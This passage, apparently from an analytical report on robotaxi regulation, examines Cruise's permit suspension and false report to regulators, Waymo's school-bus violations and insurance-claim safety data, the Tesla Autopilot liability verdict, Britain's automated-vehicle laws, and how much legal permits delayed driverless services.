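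That review was harsh even though Cruise paid for it, but its finding on intent covers only the briefings. Cruise also filed a written crash report with NHTSA and later admitted that the report was false. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise was charged with providing the report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation.

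On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, but left in place its permit for testing with a safety driver. The DMV said the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise would get the permits back once it had satisfied the department. Under the CPUC's 2020 decision, losing the DMV permit also ended Cruise's authority from the CPUC to carry passengers without a driver.

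That same day, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, a claim the CPUC called misleading. Cruise then chose to stop its cars nationwide, including those with human drivers, although the DMV's order applied only in California. A forecaster who treated each state's permit as independent would have missed the wider halt, because a company that has lost regulators' trust in one state may not want to keep driving in the others.

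### The fines and the lost business

Cruise paid three penalties and one large settlement over the crash.

| Paid to | For | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | Withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| Federal government, in a criminal case | A false report to NHTSA | $500,000 |
| The injured woman | Settlement | $8 million |

All three penalties, totaling about $2.1 million, were for what Cruise told officials after the crash, not for running her over. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. The CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise raised its offer to that amount. SFist (2024) reported the size of the settlement and said the CPUC had declined San Francisco's request for an independent investigation and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report.

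California's legislators wrote the $7,500 fine into law "as an alternative to canceling, revoking, or suspending the permit". For a company like Cruise, losing the permit was a far heavier penalty than the fine. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees. Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update.

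On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying the company in 2016, and expected to save over $1 billion a year by stopping. At that rate, the three penalties together equal less than one day's savings, or about four days' savings with the settlement included.

The whole $10 billion cannot be attributed to the suspension. General Motors attributed its decision to the time and money needed to build up the business and to growing competition, and it might have made the same decision with its permits intact. But by then Cruise had gone more than 13 months without a driverless service, and some of that competition had grown while its cars were off the road. Waymo, for example, had begun paid rides in Los Angeles.

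### Waymo, school buses and a child in Santa Monica

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, a video showed an empty Waymo in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA inferred that other such incidents had probably already happened.

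Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed it had already fixed the software, but agreed to a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and took none off the road. Waymo had finished installing the new software in November, before it filed the recall report on 10 December.

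The fix did not stop the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote employee in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's software had handled the bus correctly until the employee gave it the wrong answer, so the failure was in Waymo's operation as a whole.

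Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day, and NHTSA (2026) opened another investigation.

In November 2026, NHTSA began a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the school-bus recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

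Waymo's permission to operate expanded throughout this period. California's DMV approved a larger service area five weeks after the first school-bus investigation began, and the CPUC followed in August 2026, when both that investigation and the Santa Monica case were on record. Waymo also kept carrying passengers in Austin and Atlanta.

### Why Waymo kept its permits

The permit outcomes fit the severity of the harm well. Uber's car killed someone, Cruise's car seriously injured someone, and Waymo's car left a child with minor injuries. But severity does not fully explain the timing in San Francisco. The DMV knew on 3 October that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, but it suspended Cruise's permits only after learning that the car had also dragged the pedestrian and that Cruise had not disclosed this.

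Honesty probably mattered as well. The DMV cited misrepresentation as a ground for suspending Cruise, and Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Waymo reported the Santa Monica crash within hours. Still, Arizona suspended Uber without accusing it of hiding anything, so honesty does not guarantee that a company keeps its permission after a death. The DMV's decision also cited both doubts about Cruise's driving and a complaint about its conduct, so it is impossible to tell whether either alone would have led to the suspension.

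Cruise already had a bad record when it lost its permission. In August 2023, eight days after the CPUC's vote, the DMV had asked it to halve its fleet following several crashes, one of them with a fire engine, and Cruise complied. By 2025, Waymo had driven far more driverless miles than Cruise had, and insurers' claims data supported its case that its cars crash less often than people do. A long record also makes any one incident a smaller part of the evidence, which gives officials a reason to ask for a repair and leave the service running.

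Local politics only partly explains which companies were stopped. San Francisco officials had opposed both Waymo and Cruise, and on the day of the suspension the city attorney again called on the CPUC to reverse both companies' expansion, but the DMV suspended only Cruise. In Arizona, a governor who had courted the industry stopped Uber within eight days of the crash. Waymo's size may protect it now, since a suspension in California would strand many passengers, but this is a guess about how officials think.

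The authorities also had different powers. NHTSA, which led the school-bus investigations, can demand a recall but does not license robotaxi services. Texas had no state permit to revoke in the autumn of 2025, when Waymo refused to suspend service around schools. California had the power to act over the Santa Monica crash, but the facts of that crash were the least serious.

Uber and Cruise were suspended and Waymo was not, which fits almost any of these explanations. Waymo's crash was less severe, its reporting more candid and its safety record better, so the three cases cannot show how much each factor counted. A more informative case would be a robotaxi company with a good record that caused a death and reported it fully the same day. Uber doesn't fit that description because its safety management was weak, and Cruise doesn't because its reports were incomplete.

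## Who has paid for driverless-car crashes, and did insurance hold the cars back?

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, and Cruise settled with the woman its car had dragged, so both companies paid without a jury setting damages. Neither could blame a customer, because each ran its own cars. A company that sells cars usually can, because the buyer still has to supervise the driving. Researchers had worried since 2009 that makers would hold back safer cars for fear of paying for the crashes that remained.

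### How often a Waymo leads to a claim

The best evidence on what robotaxis cost in claims is a study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Waymo (2024) announced the results that December. The researchers counted third-party liability claims, which are demands for compensation from other people, over 25.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the count with claims against human drivers in the same areas, and with claims against drivers of only the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

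One advantage of liability claims over crash reports is that they generally leave out crashes that were somebody else's fault. A driver who runs into the back of a waiting Waymo, for example, should not add to Waymo's count. But Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric", since insurers sometimes pay for reasons other than fault.

Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The 92% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over that distance, or about 0.99 per million miles, compared with 0.079 for Waymo.

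Two claims are too few to estimate Waymo's rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 0.2 to 7.2 claims, so the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.29 per million miles. The top of that range is still 71% below the human rate.

Waymo helped produce this study of its own safety and then used it in its publicity. Swiss Re also has an interest in the result, since robotaxis are a new market for insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a more independent check, made for IIHS, a road-safety institute that insurers fund.

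The main difficulty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers was that companies and people report different things. Until 2025, federal rules made robotaxi companies log even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers took the reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 159 were left, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes to count, it was 4% higher.

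Waymo has since published its own crash figures up to June 2026. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so they can't be used to update the claims study directly. The human rates in the first three rows of the table are calculated from Waymo's rate and the percentage reduction.

| What the researchers counted | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
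|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury claims (Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024) | 25.3 million | 0.08 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Property damage claims (same study) | 25.3 million | 0.36 | 2.96 | 88% |
| Crashes worth reporting to the police (IIHS, 2021–24) | About 50 million | 1.3 | 4.0 | 68% |
| Injury crashes (Waymo, to June 2026) | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death (same) | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

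Waymo's cars are in about eight injury crashes for every injury claim they lead to, compared with about four for human drivers. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it fits the idea that other people cause most of the crashes Waymo is in. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Its rate of these was only 48% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 96% lower for collisions between vehicles at intersections. A careful car can avoid hitting the car in front more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

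All of these rates depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. No other major operator does the same, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so outsiders cannot work out how often the robotaxis of Waymo's competitors crash.

### Why the owner of a fleet can carry the risk

Most drivers buy insurance because a serious crash is unlikely but could ruin them. At the human rate above, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would face an injury claim about once in 80 years, so saving up for one isn't practical.

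A large robotaxi fleet can predict roughly what its injury claims will cost. Suppose a company's robotaxis drive 200 million miles a year, close to Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, and lead to injury claims at Waymo's rate. The company should expect about 16 claims a year, and between 8 and 24 in most years. If the average claim cost $1 million, the bill would be $16 million, or 8 cents a mile. If every claim cost $8 million, as Cruise's settlement did, the bill would be 64 cents a mile, which is a lot for a taxi, but the company could still plan for it and include it in the fare.

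The company also avoids an insurer's profit margin by paying the claims itself. Because one company runs the software, the car and the service, an injured person does not have to wait while a driver's insurer and a carmaker argue over fault.

Uber's existing business shows how far a large company can go in insuring itself. Uber owns Aleka, a Hawaii-based captive insurer, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Consumer Watchdog (2026), which campaigns against Uber on this issue, calculated that Uber funds nearly 95% of its own risk and has built up $12.46 billion in reserves. Those reserves come from a business with human drivers. Consumer Watchdog complains that Uber wants to limit what it pays crash victims so that it can spend the money on robotaxis.

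Waymo still buys some insurance from other companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Gode has compared its arrangements to a taxi company's, with the cars insured as a group. A third-party insurer pays Waymo riders' medical bills after an accident, and Waymo is working with Allianz Partners on insurance and claims for its planned launches in London and Munich. It is harder to find out how much risk Waymo keeps. Consumer Watchdog complained that the public copy of Waymo's 2018 application to test empty cars in California left out the details of the required insurance, which Waymo had called trade secrets.

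### Pricing a city with no record

An outside insurer has a harder job than the fleet owner because it has to set a price before the cars arrive in a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) explains why the usual pricing method works poorly in this situation.

Actuaries set a price using a weighted average of a customer's own record and the average for similar customers. The weight on the customer's own record is Z = w / (w + K), where w is the amount of driving on record. K is large when individual records are noisy and small when customers' underlying risks differ widely. If a fleet has 3 crashes per million miles in one city, the average across all cities is 5, and Z is 0.4, the estimate for that city is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2 crashes per million miles.

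Jang applied a more elaborate version of this to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weights were between 0.12 and 0.46, so even where Waymo had driven most, more than half of the estimate came from outside that area's own data. In a city that Waymo has just entered, the weight is zero. Jang proposes borrowing more from cities with similar streets, but the power analysis suggests that this would not clearly beat simpler methods until the cars were in about twelve cities. The crashes come from federal reports, so insurance claims would be rarer and the weights probably lower.

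Software updates make the problem worse. Human drivers as a group change slowly, so last year's claims are a good guide to next year's. But each software release can change how the whole fleet drives overnight, so an insurer cannot be sure that claims against the 2023 version are much help in predicting claims against the 2024 one. Waymo can use its own logs and simulations to judge this.

Insurance matters more for small companies. A start-up whose 20 cars together drive a million miles a year would, at Waymo's rate, face an injury claim about once in 13 years, but a single $8 million claim might bankrupt it. It also has to buy cover from an insurer that knows very little about its cars. If insurance has kept any robotaxis off the road, they probably belonged to companies like this, although a start-up that cannot get an affordable quote seldom leaves a public record.

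For Waymo, Marchant and Lindor's 2012 arithmetic has held up better than their prediction that higher liability would make driverless cars unattractive to build. They cited a study in which vehicle problems caused about 2% of crashes. If conventional carmakers were liable for 2% of the 25 injury claims expected from human drivers, they would face less than one claim. Waymo had two, so its liability per mile is probably higher than a conventional carmaker's, even though injury claims overall fell by 92%. But Waymo earns money on every trip and can raise its fares if claims rise, whereas a carmaker is paid once, when it sells the car. Nothing in Waymo's history in Arizona, California or Texas suggests that it ever waited for an insurer.

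### Makers that offered to pay

Selling cars to the public is different, mainly because the maker can leave the buyer responsible. When the driver must supervise the system, the driver's insurer pays for harm the driver causes, and the maker pays only for harm caused by a defect. The facts of a crash often favour the maker. In one case, a Tesla driver crashed into a Texas home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found in July 2026 that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

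Volvo offered to give up this protection. In October 2015 its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that Volvo would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Engineers at the time ranked liability among the hardest barriers to driverless cars. But the promise cost Volvo nothing until it sold a car that let its owner stop watching the road, and it has not sold one.

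When Mercedes launched Drive Pilot, its Level 3 traffic-jam system, it said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving, as long as the driver took over when asked. In Germany, this probably mattered more to drivers and insurers than to victims. Legislators kept strict liability for motor accidents when they adapted German law to automated cars, as Allianz's *Liability and Safety* explains, so an injured person does not have to prove that anybody was careless.

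Few people used the system. In the United States, Mercedes could sell it only in California and Nevada, for use in heavy daytime traffic on certain freeways. Fortune (2024) found that California had recorded one sale by April 2024, four months after the cars became available.

Mercedes has shelved Drive Pilot in the United States, and the revised S-Class saloon has a supervised system there instead, according to WardsAuto. A supervised system for city streets is due in Germany from the end of 2026. Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, so it probably doesn't consider the liability unbearable.

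Analysts disagree about how much liability contributed to this retreat. S&P Global (2026) names it as the main reason that Level 2 and Level 3 cars have developed so differently, because the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards. Movemnt reported that Mercedes and BMW blamed regulation and weak demand, and that Level 3 cars need expensive laser sensors. The complaint about regulation is fair, because only a few countries, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have adopted the United Nations rule change that allows Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h. The explanations also overlap, because a company that will pay for every crash has a reason to confine the system to slow traffic, which gives buyers less reason to want it.

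### The verdict against Tesla

Leaving the driver responsible has not protected Tesla completely. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides died and Angulo was badly hurt.

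At the trial in Miami in August 2025, the jury heard Musk's public statements about Autopilot, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's claims had encouraged drivers to pay less attention. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

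The jury's punitive damages make up more than four fifths of the total. Without them, Tesla would have owed $42.6 million for its share of the fault, less than the $60 million settlement it had turned down before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Templeton had expected something like this award in 2012, when he worried about angry juries.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Several outsiders filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies, including a trade association of property and casualty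 insurers, objected to requiring manufacturers to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

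A carmaker with five million cars on the road could cover an award of $243 million for less than $50 a car. But dozens of similar cases against Tesla are pending, so this award alone does not show what supervised driving will eventually cost the company. So far the cost has not made Tesla stop selling the software.

The early fear about liability fits private cars better than robotaxis. A maker that sells a Level 3 car gives up its best defence, that somebody else was driving, in return for a single payment. The few companies that tried selling these cars have pulled back. Liability probably explains part of that, but high costs and weak demand would have produced the same result, and nobody has separated the effects of the three. If the Eleventh Circuit upholds the verdict on appeal, having a driver supervise the car will protect makers less than they hoped, and the extra risk of moving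 to Level 3 will look smaller.

### Britain's answer

Britain tried to settle through legislation who pays the victim and who is legally responsible for the driving. Under the 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim first, which removes the wait that a victim may face in Florida, where a case over a 2019 crash is still on appeal.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts a particular company in charge of how the car drives, which the 2018 Act does not. Before anyone may use a car as self-driving, a minister must decide that it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and must identify the feature that makes this possible. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software developer, which is responsible for keeping the car up to that standard. This entity must be of good repute and have the money to meet its obligations,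 according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. Cars that run without anyone able to take over, such as robotaxis, can also need a licensed operator.

The two Acts give victims, insurers and regulators each a definite party to turn to. An insurer that has paid a claim still has to show that the company was at fault to get its money back, so the two companies still argue about defects, but only after the injured person has the money.

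Most of the 2024 Act still depends on detailed rules, and the government worked through several of them in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The transport department closed a call for evidence on the detailed rules, including insurance |
| 15 May | The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services came into force |
| 17 June | The government published ten draft safety principles for deciding which cars to authorise, for comment until 9 September |
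| 7 July | The government put forward regulations on the terms sellers may use to market automated vehicles |

The marketing rules concern the same problem as the Florida trial, where the jury heard how Tesla had promoted a car that still needed a driver's attention. The law firm CMS expects the whole Act, including the authorisation of self-driving cars, to be in operation in the second half of 2027. The insurer-pays-first law will be about nine years old by then, so Britain decided who would pay for these crashes long before it could authorise the cars under the new Act.

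## How much of the delay came from the law?

Passengers can ride in a driverless car only once the car is good enough and the law allows it, so service starts on the later of the two dates. If the cars are ready in 2020, the law causes no delay if the state has permitted driverless taxis since 2017, and a three-year delay if the permit comes in 2023. Permit offices publish their dates, but companies seldom say when a car became ready. Outsiders have to infer that date from how the same company fared elsewhere, which problems it was still fixing, and what companies that gave up told their investors.

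### Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020 and won permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco on 10 August 2023, 34 months later. That gap is a rough upper limit on the delay that California's permits caused, since Waymo might not have been ready to open in both cities on the same day.

For the first 357 days, Waymo had no DMV permit for commercial use, and it is unclear how much of that delay the DMV caused. Waymo then waited 438 days before applying to the CPUC, which took the remaining 241 days to process the application. Only those 241 days were clearly a wait for officials. The cars evidently worked by then, since Waymo could already give free rides with nobody at the wheel.

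Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017, and Austin had no permit process. Yet Waymo opened there 53 months after Phoenix, and later than in San Francisco, which had the strictest permit process of these cities. Permits therefore did not decide the order in which Waymo opened them. San Francisco's bigger market probably mattered more.

San Francisco is also harder to drive in than Phoenix. According to Waymo, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. These figures leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. A car that was ready for Phoenix in 2020 may have needed another year or two of work before it was ready for San Francisco, and the 34-month ceiling includes that time as legal delay.

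Comparisons between places have two other problems. Companies start where driving is easy, and Phoenix had both easy streets and easy rules, so we cannot tell from its early opening which mattered more. Regulators also react to the technology. The United Nations forum adopted its rule for Level 3 cars after Audi had presented such a car. California may have been slow to write rules for empty cars partly because few companies were ready to run them, in which case slow engineering caused some of the delay in permits.

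### What Waymo still lacked in Arizona

In the 32 months between Waymo's ride-hailing permit in Arizona and its public driverless service, the obstacles were mostly technical and commercial.

Rare situations were one cause of the delay. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA explains that driving software learns from labelled examples and fails in unpredictable ways when a street does not match them. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had guessed where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct readings from lidar, a laser sensor. Engineers can fix that mistake, but they cannot list every unusual object in advance, and software trained on one city's buses may misjudge those in another.

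None of the four crashes the adviser lists as software failures involved a Waymo, but Waymo's software still handles some situations badly. In 2026 Waymo paused service in five cities after a software patch failed to stop its cars from driving into standing water, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*.

The cars also need help from people. A driverless car that is unsure what to do stops, which is usually safe for the passenger but can block the street. In February 2023, a Waymo held up traffic in San Francisco because its back door was not completely closed. On another occasion, about 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their remote-operations centre, and the resulting jam trapped a driver. So before a company can remove the safety driver, it needs remote staff, crews who can fetch a stranded car, and a dependable wireless connection.

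### The miles needed to show safety

Even if a driverless car had been ready, it would have been hard to show that it was. In the RAND study *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate that it was as safe as human drivers.

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless car had exactly that rate, its chance of completing any one mile without a death would be R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of completing n miles without one would be Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than this, it has to drive far enough that a car with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

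0.05 = Rⁿ, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

The 275 million miles are a minimum because the calculation assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated distances for an imperfect car, and for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

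| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

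The required distance falls quickly if the car is much safer than human drivers. By the formula behind the last row, a fleet that halved injuries would need about 16 million miles to show it, instead of 161 million. Waymo has covered 271.3 million driverless miles with an injury-crash rate well under half the human one, so its advantage on injuries is well established in the places it serves. About three of its crashes caused a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58, though the evidence on deaths alone is weaker.

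No American state has required test distances close to these. Even California's new rules require only 100,000 test miles in total from makers of ordinary-sized cars. In 2024, four years after the Phoenix opening, Swiss Re and Waymo still had only 25.3 million driverless miles to study, less than a tenth of RAND's minimum for assessing deaths. Waymo must therefore have relied on other evidence when it opened in Phoenix. Kalra and Paddock had recommended using such evidence, including simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot schemes, along with rules that officials would revise as evidence came in. They also warned that some uncertainty would remain, which would be awkward for insurers and regulators. Arizona left the judgement to Waymo, which moved slowly.

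### Cost per car

Waymo's older robotaxi, a converted Jaguar, cost about $200,000 by Morgan Stanley's estimate, and its new Ojai van costs about $125,000. According to Sherwood News, the Jaguar itself sold for around $75,000 and the equipment added $120,000 to $130,000, while a van similar to the Ojai retails for around $38,000 and the newer equipment adds about $85,000.

Waymo puts the cost of the new equipment much lower, at under $20,000 a vehicle, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). Adding a $38,000 van would bring the total to less than $60,000 per robotaxi, under half of Morgan Stanley's estimate. The two figures may cover different parts, and only Waymo knows its actual costs.

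A busy car spreads its price over many rides. Waymo's California cars each completed roughly 170 rides a week in September 2026. If a car lasted five years at that pace, a $200,000 car would cost about $4.50 a ride and a $125,000 car about $2.80, not counting charging, cleaning, repairs and remote staff. Each ride would have cost several times as much in a small early fleet with few customers. In San Francisco, Waymo also could not legally recover any of this cost through fares on driverless rides until August 2023.

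### Why Argo closed

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen owned jointly, closed in October 2022. It had started in 2017 with a $1 billion investment, according to Covering Companies (2022), and had grown to around 2,000 employees. It was running taxis with Lyft in Austin and Miami, and working with Walmart on grocery deliveries in the same cities. Texas and Florida demanded far less of driverless car companies than California did, so Argo's main services were where the law was least likely to stop them.

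*Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) quotes at length from an earnings call where Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, explained the decision. Farley said the industry had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 cars, "and yet no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". He called deploying them broadly "perhaps the toughest technical problem of our time". The cars still needed cheap and reliable sensors, software that could run on limited computing power without cutting an electric car's range, and neural networks that drove more safely than people in complicated cities. Ford took a $2.7 billion write-down when it left Argo.

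Ford moved its money to driver assistance, which it considered more achievable in the near term. People familiar with the matter told Fortune (2022) that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to leave too. Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, said "focus and speed count" in developing future technologies. Volkswagen still pursued Level 4 and planned a driverless service in Hamburg.

Neither owner blamed regulators. This is fairly good evidence that the law was not the main obstacle, since blaming it would have been less embarrassing than telling shareholders that the technology was too hard and the business unprofitable. Ghosn had blamed the law in 2014, while his company was still trying to develop driverless cars. But Farley's word "profitable" may also cover legal costs, because a robotaxi company pays for its own crashes. In April 2024, analysts at the bank HSBC listed four hurdles to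 fully autonomous cars: the time needed to develop and validate them, a smaller car market, doubtful returns for owners, and the risk that manufacturers would be liable for accidents. Only the last is legal, but it also affects returns.

Argo's closure is also better evidence about Argo than about the whole industry. Farley thought profitable autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off", but less than ten months later Waymo had permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco. Uber's sale of its self-driving unit and General Motors' decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis are harder to interpret, because both followed crashes that had led officials to suspend testing or service.

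### New York and Chicago

The law became a clearer obstacle once the cars worked. There is no good example from before October 2020 of an American robotaxi service that was ready for the public and waiting only for permission, but there are several now.

In February 2026, Waymo began driverless rides in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio, in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). Five days earlier, Governor Hochul's office had confirmed that she had withdrawn her robotaxi proposal. Waymo could therefore launch in three new cities at once in Texas, where state law allowed it, but could not launch in New York.

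Waymo has kept trying to change the law in New York. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that a new Waymo-backed advocacy group began campaigning for self-driving cars in the state in September and recruited a former head of its Department of Motor Vehicles. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were mapping Chicago's streets in November while a bill for a pilot programme stalled in the Illinois legislature and ride-hailing drivers warned of lost jobs. Waymo probably expects its cars to work in both places, since companies seldom pay for mapping and lobbying where they expect their product to fail.

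Winter might still delay Waymo in both cities after the law changed. The five metropolitan areas in its published safety record get no appreciable snow, and it opened in Denver, where it does snow, only in September 2026. Its newest lidar is supposed to see through heavy snow, but Waymo has little public record of carrying passengers in such weather.

### The delay, city by city

In September 2012 Brin said that ordinary people would experience the technology within five years, so the table measures every delay from September 2017. It counts the months until the public could ride with nobody at the wheel or, in San Francisco, until Waymo could charge for such rides. The last column shows how much of that time permits could explain.

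| City | Service began | Months late | Months that permits could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | 36 | None found |
| San Francisco | August 2023 | 70 | 8 to 34 |
| Austin | March 2025 | 89 | None found |
| San Diego | September 2026 | 107 | 0 to 7, counting only the CPUC's review |
| New York | Not yet | 110 by December 2026 | Unknown, and growing |

In San Francisco, permits explain between about 11% and 48% of the delay. The true share is probably in the lower half of that range, because the streets are harder to drive on than Phoenix's and Waymo waited 438 days before it filed the last application. In Phoenix and Austin, the whole delay came from technology, cost and Waymo's choice of where to go first. Nobody outside Waymo can separate these causes, since a safer car costs more to develop and a cheaper one may have fewer sensors. New York's share cannot be calculated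 without knowing when Waymo would have opened there, but each month that it could have opened and did not adds to the law's share.

### Did strict rules change how companies built the cars?

Counting the months spent waiting for permits misses any effect the law had on development. California did not take applications to test empty cars until April 2018, and Waymo now argues that such testing matters a great deal. In August 2026, its head of AI foundations, Srikanth Thirumalai, published ten lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles. According to *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026), one lesson was that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", because neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace experience with no human in the car.

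If Waymo is right, California's rule kept companies from doing the most useful kind of testing on the streets near their own offices. They could do it in Arizona, so the rule mostly moved the work rather than stopping it. But Phoenix's streets are easier for a car learning to drive alone, so the law may have caused some of the extra engineering that San Francisco needed. In that case, the law's share of the San Francisco delay would be closer to the top of the range.

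The law may also have steered investment. A carmaker can sell a supervised system without a robotaxi permit and leave the driver responsible for most crashes, which makes driver assistance attractive to a company like Ford. Ford's stated reason for choosing driver assistance was that it was achievable sooner, which would have been true under any law. Waymo has a reason to disparage the supervised route, because its rival Tesla is taking it. Tesla trains its software on data from customers who supervise their own cars. If its new Cybercab service grows large with nobody supervising each car, supervised driving will have proved a workable route to Level 4, and investment in it will not count as a cause of delay.

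## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm, and will insurers cover it?

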